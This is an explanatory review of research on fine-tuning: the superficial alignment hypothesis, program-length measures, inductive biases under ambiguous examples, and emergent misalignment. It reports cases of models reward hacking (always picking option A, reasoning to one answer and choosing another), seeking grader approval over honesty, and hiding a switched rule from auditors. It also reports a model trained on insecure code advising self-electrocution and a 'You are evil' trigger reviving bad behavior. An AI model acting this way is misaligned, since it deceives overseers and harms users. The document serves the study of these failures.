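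Lin and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models token by token. At 77.7% of positions, the chat model's token was also the base model's top choice, and most of the exceptions were words like "However" and "cannot." This is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because at each position the base model was given the chat model's answer so far. Once the chat model had begun a refusal, the base model only had to continue it, even though a single token at the start can decide whether the model helps someone make a weapon.

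URIAL had limits that the average scores did not show. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested it on more models and reported that it matched official fine-tuning for only two of them, both from the original study. URIAL also did significantly worse in the second turn of a conversation, perhaps because its examples contained only one turn. Lin and colleagues themselves suggested that coding, mathematics and autonomous agents might still need fine-tuning.

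LIMA and URIAL are now mainly of historical interest, because recent base models have already trained on many requests with answers.

### More data, new facts and deeper layers

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and two-step questions to test whether the benefits run out quickly, as they should if fine-tuning only selects a style. Performance *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law, *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*), where *b* is a constant for each model and task. Under such a law, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, so the gains slow but continue until the score nears its ceiling.

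They also found that the models' format errors on mathematics and two-step questions had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. This fits the hypothesis for style but is inconclusive for ability, since a latent ability can also improve with more data.

Fine-tuning can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They trained the model on a direct question about each event, then asked questions that required a further step, such as who that artist's father is. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12% to 37%. For a copy first trained on two-step reasoning about older facts, it rose from 27% to 55%. So a hundred examples can teach a model facts it did not learn in pretraining. This is compatible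 with the hypothesis, which says only that "almost all" of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate superficial knowledge from deeper knowledge inside the network. A language model's last layer converts its internal state into a score for every possible next token. They trained only this layer of Llama 2's base model to imitate the probabilities of the official chat version. They reasoned that such a change can restyle an answer but can't alter how the model works it out. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter model. A lower harm score is better.

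| Version of Llama 2 7B | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Truthful and informative answers | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Official chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |
| Base model with new last layer | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| Base model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |

The new layer matched the chat version's safety on this test but reproduced only about half of its gain in mathematics. In one example, the model with the new layer set out a bakery bill step by step, as the chat version did, but added it up wrongly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the new layer recovered only about two thirds of the gain in truthful answers.

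For safety, the content of the examples mattered far more than their number. Fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples made the model more harmful than the base model, at both model sizes. Only 13 of those examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, and a model that follows instructions better presumably follows harmful ones better too. URIAL has only three examples, but one of them responds to a question about torturing a friend, and its prompt includes an instruction to behave responsibly.

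Zhou and colleagues had reported safe answers to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. They used a much larger model and different prompts, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But with only 30 prompts, the true rate of safe answers could have been from about 60% to 90%.

Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge a model already has by changing layers well before the last one. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked base models and their post-trained versions whether statements with and without a negation were true. Linear probes could tell almost perfectly in every model whether a statement was true, yet several base models answered badly, and post-training improved their answers. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other and traced the improvement to the middle layers. Training only the last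 layer would therefore be a poor test of whether the model already had the knowledge.

### The length of the shortest program

Some of these researchers measured "superficial" by the number of examples, others by the layers that changed or by whether a prompt was enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed a common measure, the length of a computer program in bits.

They begin with a task *T*, which consists of possible inputs, a probability for each and a rule for scoring outputs. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A program's score is its average over the inputs, weighted by their probabilities. Let δ be a target score, such as 0.9. The complexity of the task at that target is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

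$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\,\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of word problems, it would need to include all the knowledge of English, shopping and arithmetic it uses, so it is presumably very long. The shortest program that reaches a higher target is at least as long.

The next step gives the program free use of a pretrained model with parameters θ. The complexity given the model, written *C*(*T*₍δ₎ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help. It can't exceed the original complexity, because a program may ignore the model. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task:

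$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program has ten billion bits without the model and 4,000 with it. The model then contains almost all the information the task requires. It contains no information about the company's code of eight random letters, so both programs must include the code in full. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks have a program that is long without the model and short with it, even when the target is high.

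Nobody can compute these lengths exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine which of those will ever finish running. An upper bound is easier to find, because any program that works is at least as long as the shortest one. Researchers can therefore show that a task needs little information beyond the model by finding a short program, but failing to find one doesn't show that the task needs a lot.

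The information contained in the model is even harder to measure. Showing that it is large requires a lower bound on the length of the shortest program that works without the model, but finding a program gives only an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore measured only the program that uses the model.

### Compressed examples, adapters and prompts

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs consisted of Python scripts and any data the scripts loaded. They treated standard software libraries as part of the machine, so the libraries added nothing to a program's length. They built the programs in three ways, each based on an earlier argument that fine-tuning is superficial.

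One kind of program stores compressed training examples. It uses the model to decompress a batch, trains the model on that batch, and then moves on to the next. Because the compression uses the model's predictions, an example takes the same number of bits as in Donoway and colleagues' measure, and text that the model already predicts well takes very few.

Another kind of program contains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model's layers. The researchers train the adapter beforehand on as much data as they like, and the program stores only the final parameter values, usually at 16 bits each. A third kind contains a compressed prompt, which can include examples or an explanation of the task, as in URIAL.

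Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed examples among those of medium length and adapters among the longest. A fine-tuning set can add no more information than the combined size of its compressed examples and a short training script. For SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, the full mathematics set came to about 30 million bits. If that figure covers all 395,000 examples, each took about 76 bits on average, and a thousand at that rate would take less than ten kilobytes. The first thousand would take more than that, because the model predicts later examples better after training on earlier ones.

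### How short the programs were

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3 on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase." They started from base models saved before midtraining, and therefore before Olmo 3 was trained on millions of requests with answers.

| Base model | Task | Program length | Score |
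|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Mathematics | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Mathematics | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| All three | Instruction following | just over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) | Highest reached |

Before adaptation, Olmo 3 7B scored 22.63 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. On mathematics, the unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

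The program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% is about as long as a short paragraph, and most of it is probably routine code. The script that runs a base model without adapting it takes 2,952 bits, so the adaptation added only about 1,400. That is hardly enough to contain a method for solving word problems, so the mathematics must have come from pretraining.

The best scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, took programs thousands of times as long as word problems did, although IFEval's rules seem simpler. It is unclear whether the task needs that much information or the search missed a shorter program. IFEval also tests instruction following only narrowly. Even an Olmo 3 7B with random parameters in place of pretrained ones reached 26.6% after adaptation, presumably because a text can follow a rule such as avoiding commas without making sense.

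Post-training greatly shortened the programs needed to reach a model's best scores. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for instruction following. For the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) had almost no effect on scores. SmolLM3's base version needed about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model, to reach its best mathematics score.

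Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes knowledge from pretraining easier to access. That is plausible, but a model that had learned the tasks from scratch in post-training would also need only a short program afterward. The researchers note that post-training for both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, and they ran two further tasks to separate out this effect. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%. They found no program that brought the base model to that level, although one certainly exists, since a program can contain the post-trained model itself.

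### Answers to the earlier critics

They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the definition should include a target score. Some tasks may require a lot of information to reach 95% but very little to reach 70%, so scores that keep rising with more data don't refute the hypothesis. Olmo 3 32B fits this description, since most of its gain in mathematics came from the first few thousand bits.

The reply works, but it weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high its score, for an adaptation to count as superficial, because they see no principled place to draw the line. The curve is more informative than a verdict either way, since a supporter can always point to the part where a little information brings a large gain, and a critic to the part where the last few points take megabytes.

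Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Chen and colleagues by measuring, in bits, the length of the programs that the last-layer method produces. On Olmo 3 7B, these programs were neither short nor accurate. The last layer is large. In Llama 2 7B, it has about 131 million parameters, which take up some 260 megabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to restrict the term "superficial" to knowledge that a linear layer can extract, and Laubrock's results on negation support them. But Chen and colleagues had asked which parts of the network have to change, and that can't be determined from the length of a program.

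### From short programs to alignment

Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with research on AI safety. Their caution is justified, because a computer can score mathematics, translation and instruction following, but a scoring rule for honesty would have to identify the truth correctly even where no person can check. If a human grader supplies the scores, the experiment measures the length of the shortest program whose answers the grader approves.

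A short program can also specify bad behavior. A few words would turn an instruction to decline harmful requests into one to fulfill them. For a model that understands both "tell the truth" and "tell the truth if someone can check", the two rules probably differ by only a few dozen bits. Proving that honesty takes under 5,000 bits would not show which of these rules a set of examples had taught.

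In Laubrock, training on 2,000 labeled examples taught a model to judge whether German news texts were written by a person or an AI. Its judgments also improved on textbook summaries, but on chat messages it tended to rate the human ones as more likely to be AI-written than the AI ones. Although the labels were correct and the training set was twice the size of LIMA's, the examples favored a rule that fails on chat.

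That a short program exists also doesn't mean a small data set would lead a model to it. The program's length doesn't include the search that produced it, and the researchers trained their adapters on full data sets. Even for a 1,400-bit program, the prior-weighted bound needs nearly 20,000 examples before its guarantee applies, although training may succeed with far fewer.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) changed only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that had already been through post-training. With reinforcement learning, its score on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do as well. Reinforcement learning therefore found a 26-byte solution that imitating good answers did not, but only after grading about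 90,000 answers to 7,500 problems.

Some of that gain may have come from better formatting, because the unmodified model scores 88.2% on the same benchmark in a different test setup. Still, training just 13 parameters on harder problems raised the model's score on questions from the AMC, a school mathematics contest, from 30% to 54.5%. Researchers separately dispute whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning can do so as well if the demonstrations are good enough.

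Average scores are a further problem for alignment because they can hide rare disasters. A model that gives a disastrous answer to one request in 10,000 scores 99.99%. It would get through a test of 1,000 random requests without a disaster about nine times in ten, but it would produce around 1,000 disasters a day if users sent it ten million requests a day. In a comment on *MetaAI*, a reader distinguishes a model that gives good answers 99.7% of the time from one that we can be 99.7% confident will *always* be safe. The reader calls the first figure horrifyingly low for a dangerous system but would happily accept the second.

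Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that the model will misbehave on each test request, instead of just recording whether it did. The highest probability they find grows predictably with the number of requests, so they can forecast failures in up to 1,000 times as many requests as they tested.

A measure of task complexity could account for rare failures by setting a much higher target, such as 99.9999%, or by penalizing one disaster more than it rewards thousands of good answers. The shortest program that meets the target might then be much longer, because it would have to handle unusual requests that barely affect an ordinary average. Nobody has measured how much longer, and a thousand curated examples may not include any of these requests.

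## How a pretrained model chooses between rules that fit the same examples

When a request falls outside the fine-tuning examples, a model's answer depends on which rule it learned from them. To identify that rule, researchers can fine-tune the model on examples that fit two rules equally well, which puts it in the position of a child who has heard only simple questions. They then test it on cases where the rules give different answers. Because the examples favor neither rule, the model's answers reveal its inductive bias.

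*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 79 transformers to turn statements into questions, using only sentences where moving the first auxiliary gives the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. Researchers call this the poverty-of-the-stimulus design. All 79 models reached perfect accuracy on such sentences, but their behavior varied on sentences where the two rules give different results.

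### Representing a feature and preferring it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the design to compare versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. RoBERTa learns by filling in missing words. Each version had to sort sentences into two classes, labeled 1 and 0.

In one task, the sentences labeled 1 were those whose main verb ends in *-ing*. They were also the only training sentences that contained the word "the." A simplified version looks like this:

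- Training, label 1: "The cats who eat mice are purring."
- Training, label 0: "Cats who are eating mice purr."
- Test: "Cats who eat mice are purring."

A model that learned the rule about the main verb gives the test sentence the label 1, while a model that learned to look for "the" gives it the label 0. Warstadt and colleagues built 20 such tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features, such as having an irregular past-tense verb, with each of five surface features, such as being in title case.

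Each model's score was the correlation between its answers and the linguistic rule's answers on the test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule, −1 that it always followed the surface rule, and 0 that it favored neither. A model that follows the linguistic rule on 75% of the sentences in each class scores 0.5.

A low score would be uninformative if the model couldn't detect the linguistic feature at all, so the researchers also fine-tuned every model on each feature separately, with unambiguous examples. They set aside results for features that a model failed to learn this way. They tested 12 models of their own, three each trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and the published RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion. Testing all 13 models with three learning rates and several versions of each task took 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

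Most models, even those pretrained on only a million words, learned most features almost perfectly when the examples fit only one rule. The exceptions were adjectives and one grammatical construction, which models needed about 100 million words to learn to detect. When the examples fit both a surface rule and a linguistic one, all the models trained on a billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface rule. Only the 30-billion-word model leaned toward the linguistic rule, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time. For some features, then, models needed over a thousand times as much text to prefer a rule based on the feature as to represent the feature.

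Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 ambiguous training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with diagnostic ones that favored the linguistic rule.

| Pretraining text | Share of diagnostic examples at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Above 1%, if at all |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
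| About 30 billion | Already partly ahead with none |

On the task that paired irregular verbs with title case, 10 diagnostic examples were enough for the model trained on 30 billion words to adopt the verb rule. The models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. With enough of these examples, which contradicted the title-case rule, the models trained on 1 million words stopped relying on title case but never adopted the verb rule.

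These results are averages over very different pairs of competing rules. Most models ignored sentence length even without diagnostic examples, but they strongly favored title case. Also, only one model was trained on the largest amount of text. Other researchers had trained it on a broader mix of text, so the amount may not be the only reason for its advantage.

### Which feature wins

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that such differences depend on how easily the model can detect each feature and on how much of the training data contradicts the rival rule.

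They called the ease of detection *extractability*. To measure it, they trained a classifier to detect a feature and added up the cost of its predictions in bits as it learned, much as Donoway and colleagues do for language models. A classifier that quickly becomes accurate has a low total, called the description length. For an intended feature *t* and a rival feature *s*,

$$\text{relative extractability of } t=\frac{\text{description length of } s}{\text{description length of } t}$$

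A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to detect than its rival.

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network, with no pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers. The rival feature was whether a sequence contained a 2. When the intended feature was whether it contained a 1, the two were about equally easy to detect, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the rival. When the intended feature was whether the first number equaled the last, it was much harder to detect, with a description length about a thousand times the rival's. The network failed to learn it even when a large share of the examples contradicted the rival.

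They then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features with 2,000 sentences per pair. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that gave nearly perfect results. This share was smaller when the intended feature was more extractable, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was more extractable than the rival, T5 learned the right rule with no counterexamples. BERT and T5 could both learn every intended feature by itself with over 99% accuracy, so their failures on ambiguous data again came from a preference for the rival feature.

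Lovering and colleagues note that their correlations don't establish that extractability causes a model's choice. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested causation more directly in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by varying how easily a network could pick up a feature. In one experiment, the color of a circle and the color of a square each gave a clue to an image's class. Enlarging the circle made an image classifier rely more on the circle's color. With a large enough circle, the classifier favored that color even when the square's color was the more reliable clue. This is good evidence of a causal effect, although these networks had no language pretraining.

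The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning, at least in a small model. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a movie-review prompt had some feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and negative text otherwise. For the most extractable features, the model learned the intended rule without counterexamples. For three features that were harder to extract, it needed 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples.

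The last of these figures is doubtful, because all the counterexamples called for negative text and a model that always wrote negatively would handle them perfectly. On the hardest task, GPT-2's reward on prompts that called for positive text dropped sharply as the counterexamples increased, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned to always write negatively.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

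A model can also face ambiguous examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 sixteen labeled texts. In one case, the texts labeled 1 were positive reviews of movies and those labeled 0 were negative reviews of restaurants. GPT-3 then labeled new reviews by sentiment rather than topic. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow clues such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions used the meaning.

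The researchers then tried to steer both versions toward the less standard rule, such as topic instead of sentiment. Without help, the instruction-trained version gave the answer that fit this rule 30.5% of the time. Describing the rule in an instruction added 24 points, and including diagnostic examples added 21. For the original GPT-3, the instruction slightly lowered the rate, while diagnostic examples added 19 points. Post-training had apparently made the model much better at using a description of the rule. Neither method worked reliably against a strong bias. The instruction-trained model kept sorting reviews by sentiment when instructed to sort by punctuation and, in a separate test, when given diagnostic examples that favored punctuation.

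People have biases of this kind too. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and models sentences that differed in two features at once, such as whether they mentioned an animal and whether they were set outdoors. With only two examples and no hint about the category, people mostly guessed, as expected. But when the category was negation, every participant got it right, presumably because "not" stands out.

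With up to 20 examples, the best model identified the intended feature more often than people did. That model was both large and trained on human feedback, and neither size nor feedback training was enough alone. Every model still did considerably worse than an ideal learner, which would answer perfectly once the examples ruled out the alternative.

### Profit or charter

These models are now old and small. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) applied the design to newer models, with rules closer to a real conflict of motives. The model acts as a clerk in an invented world and assigns crews to trading voyages. One possible rule is to choose the cheapest crew. The other is to follow a charter that never mentions cost. The charter excludes unqualified crews, then gives priority to those with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules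 for breaking ties.

Each model trained on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the charter's choice, and was then tested on assignments where the two differed. In other runs, diagnostic examples that favored either the charter or profit replaced 164 of the training assignments, or 2%.

The table shows how often each model followed the charter on the test. Before fine-tuning, these models had trained only on general text and ordinary instructions, so the first column of results shows their bias with no special preparation.

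| Model | Ambiguous examples only | With 164 favoring the charter | With 164 favoring profit | All 8,192 favoring the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 11% | 12% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 8% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 85% | 10% | 96% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 37% | 77% | 5% | 98% |

The smallest model could learn to follow the charter, since it did so 96% of the time when every example required it. But 164 diagnostic examples had almost no effect on that model, while the same examples led the three larger models to usually follow the charter. Warstadt and colleagues found a similar pattern with more pretraining. Diagnostic examples could push the larger models toward profit just as easily, so their sensitivity to these examples helps only if the examples favor the right rule.

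When trained on the ambiguous examples alone, none of these models clearly preferred the charter, so size had not produced a bias toward the more principled rule. The figures in that column are also noisy, ranging from 26% to 43% across four runs of Gemma 3 27B that differed only in the amount of unrelated training text. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, but the diagnostic examples changed the larger models' results by far more than this variation. Baines and colleagues tested no share of diagnostic examples between zero and 2%, so fewer than 164 might have been enough.

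They also gave some models a strong bias before fine-tuning by midtraining them on documents about one of the rules. After 190 million tokens about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it 90% of the time when the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, but 13% of the time with 164 examples favoring profit. When the documents were about profit instead, 164 examples favoring the charter had a smaller effect, reducing profitable choices from 92% to 46%, still slightly more than the 38% that followed the charter.

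In conversation, the model that had switched to profit still answered questions on the charter's clauses about as well as the model that followed them, and its stated preference was for rules over profit about as often. An auditor who only talked to the two models would have had trouble telling them apart.

### The right working and the wrong answer

A model can work out the correct answer and then choose a different one. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but the examples fit two rules, "solve the problem" and "choose A."

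On 135 new problems with the answers shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about chance. A copy trained on shuffled answers got about 67%. Llama 3.1 8B also dropped, to 31%, but the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 mostly kept solving the problems. Size may help within a family of models, but Llama did worse than the slightly smaller 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

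In about 29% of its answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the correct number in its written reasoning but selected a wrong option. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share was 19% by the same check but 66% when a language model judged the reasoning. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though both measures found far more of these cases than in the copies trained on shuffled answers. The training may also have encouraged the shortcut, because in its first stage the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

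Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps on shuffled problems, which are mostly diagnostic because "choose A" usually fails on them. Many models recovered on mathematics, but two of the three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on questions from subjects such as biology and management. The exact figure is unreliable because there were only 50 such questions, but the gap between mathematics and these subjects is large. Diagnostic examples in one subject can therefore correct a rule in that subject without correcting it in others.

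### Steering with the training prompt

Developers can also influence which rule a model learns without changing the training answers. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the training answers were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the trained model answered neutral prompts playfully but with almost none of the brevity that ordinary training would have produced. Presumably the model learned to give short answers in response to the request, so it had little tendency to give them without it.

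The unwanted trait does not disappear, however. Another 2025 paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, describes models that learned to write insecure code under an instruction to be malicious. Training with that instruction kept their default behavior normal, but a prompt such as "You are evil" still easily brought out bad behavior.

### Diagnostic examples for honesty

A diagnostic example for honesty needs a question that the grader gets wrong, like the one about the Great Wall of China. For another example, suppose a user asks whether a sorting function works, and the function passes all five of the grader's tests but crashes on an empty list. A model following the approval rule would say that it works, while one following the truth rule would warn about the empty list.

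*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines rewards for this kind of question. If the model says that a function is faulty and gives an input on which it fails, a program can confirm this by running the function. If the model says that the function is correct, tests can refute the claim but can't confirm it. A test-based reward therefore goes to a model that says "correct" whenever the tests miss a fault. These cases distinguish the two rules, but they favor approval.

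Errors like these could matter even if they are rare. In the experiment with the trading crews, a strong bias toward the charter was overturned when only 2% of the examples favored profit. A grader who approves false answers to 2% of the training questions might likewise teach a model to seek approval. The comparison is loose because the 164 examples consistently followed one simple rule, while a grader's mistakes may be so scattered that the model treats them as noise. Mistakes with a common cause, such as a shared misconception, would be easier to learn from.

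Nobody has measured how many diagnostic examples a model would need to learn honesty. In the experiments above, some cases required none, some required 10 in 10,000, and others required a large share of the data, depending on the model and on how easily it could extract the two features. Truth is probably easy to extract for simple statements, since Laubrock's probes could detect it almost perfectly. It may be much harder for the difficult questions on which graders make mistakes.

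A theoretical argument from Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, suggests what the number depends on. They consider an idealized Bayesian learner choosing between a simple solution and a more complex, intended one. After *n* examples, where *n* is large,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{simple})}{P(\text{intended})}\approx \Delta\lambda\,\ln n-n\,\Delta\ell$$

Here Δλ is the extra complexity of the intended solution, and Δℓ is how much worse the simple one fits an average example. If all the examples are ambiguous, Δℓ is zero. More data then makes the learner favor the simple solution more strongly, because a complex solution works only when the network's parameters have fairly exact values, and more data requires them to be more exact.

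Diagnostic examples make Δℓ positive. Suppose that Δλ is 10 and that each diagnostic example counts against the simple solution by 5 units. The intended solution then wins with 19 diagnostic examples among 10,000, or 28 among a million. These values are invented, and real training may not behave like an ideal Bayesian learner. But if the formula is roughly right, developers need only slightly more diagnostic examples as the ambiguous data grows. The truth may also not be the more complex of the two rules, because approval requires a model of what the grader believes, which may itself be complicated.

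Finding the right kinds of examples is probably harder than finding enough of them. Developers can collect popular misconceptions, or plant faults in code and hide them from the grader. These examples would give the model evidence against the rule "say what this grader will approve." But they would still fit the rule "say what the people who wrote the examples will approve," because those people knew the answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that training cannot include questions too difficult for humans to evaluate. Those are the questions on which the truth differs from what the best-informed person would approve, so no example that people can label correctly will distinguish the two.

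Researchers can still test for approval-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes models trained on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty, or the other way around. Changing these beliefs affected a model from late in reinforcement learning much more than it affected an earlier version. When the late model believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promises in only 9% of cases, far less often than when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. A model that keeps its promises during a test may therefore do so only because it expects the grader to reward honesty.

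## Narrow training sets with broad effects

In the experiments with title case, trading crews and option A, the researchers knew both candidate rules before they started. A fine-tuning set also fits rules that nobody has thought of, and a model may follow one of those. Jan Betley and colleagues found such a case by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes.

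### Insecure code and unrelated harm

The training set consisted of about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a vulnerability. Yet *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

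Most of the model's answers were still harmless. About 20% were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterward for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports these figures and a repeat of the experiment on GPT-4o, in which 7.5% of answers to the same eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code. The harm also varied by question. When asked for its wish, the model scored 32 points lower than the copy on a 100-point alignment scale, but when a user complained of boredom, it scored less than 3 points lower. It still refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the copy, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

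*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the two controls in the original study. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, so vulnerable code alone does not produce the effect. This is probably because a well-meaning assistant would hardly ever hide a security hole in a user's program, while a malicious one might. If the user asks for the hole to teach a class, both assistants would write the same code, so the example is no longer evidence of malice.

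### From insecure code to a latent character

The examples fit both a narrow rule, "put security holes in code," and a broad one, "harm people." None of them concerns electricity or quick cash, so the model must have learned in pretraining what harmful advice on those subjects looks like. Many researchers go further and conclude that fine-tuning brought out a malicious character already latent in the model. This is the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, except that here the model generalized by an unwanted rule.

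The claim about pretraining is safe, but it leaves open how much training it takes to make harmful advice the default. Six thousand examples is not a tiny number, since 450 blatant ones were enough to teach Kane and colleagues' control models to misbehave. There is also no such control for GPT-4o, because nobody has a version of it trained without text about villains.

### Characters in the pretrained model

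In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They found that the feature that best pushed the original model toward misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters.

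Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran similar tests on four open models. Training on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. They then strengthened one feature at a time in copies trained on sound advice. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a feature that normally responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode made 62% of answers misaligned. Weakening features of this kind in the misaligned models reduced their rate of misaligned answers to about 1% in the best cases. Features chosen at random had almost no effect.

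This is good evidence that features present before fine-tuning can cause the behavior, but weaker evidence for a single character. Only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues picked as apparently relevant produced misalignment. The three strongest in Gemma 2 9B produced different kinds of misalignment, including megalomania and rigid views on gender.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most, to find out what kind of text might have formed them. Many were about villains and domination. But fine-tuning on a thousand such documents, cleaned up and paired with matching questions, made at most 4.6% of answers misaligned, and a third of the answers in that run were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote, inspired by the same documents, raised the rate to 10.4% with less incoherence.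 Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character formed in pretraining to the assistant's role, and that ordinary web text doesn't do this. They could not determine whether the question-and-answer style or the machine-written wording made the difference.

Training data apparently does not have to be machine-written to cause broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, produced it with chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers had the larger effect, but the most upvoted ones also had some, which the model adopting a villainous character would hardly explain. Part of the effect may be that any further training erodes the model's earlier safety training.

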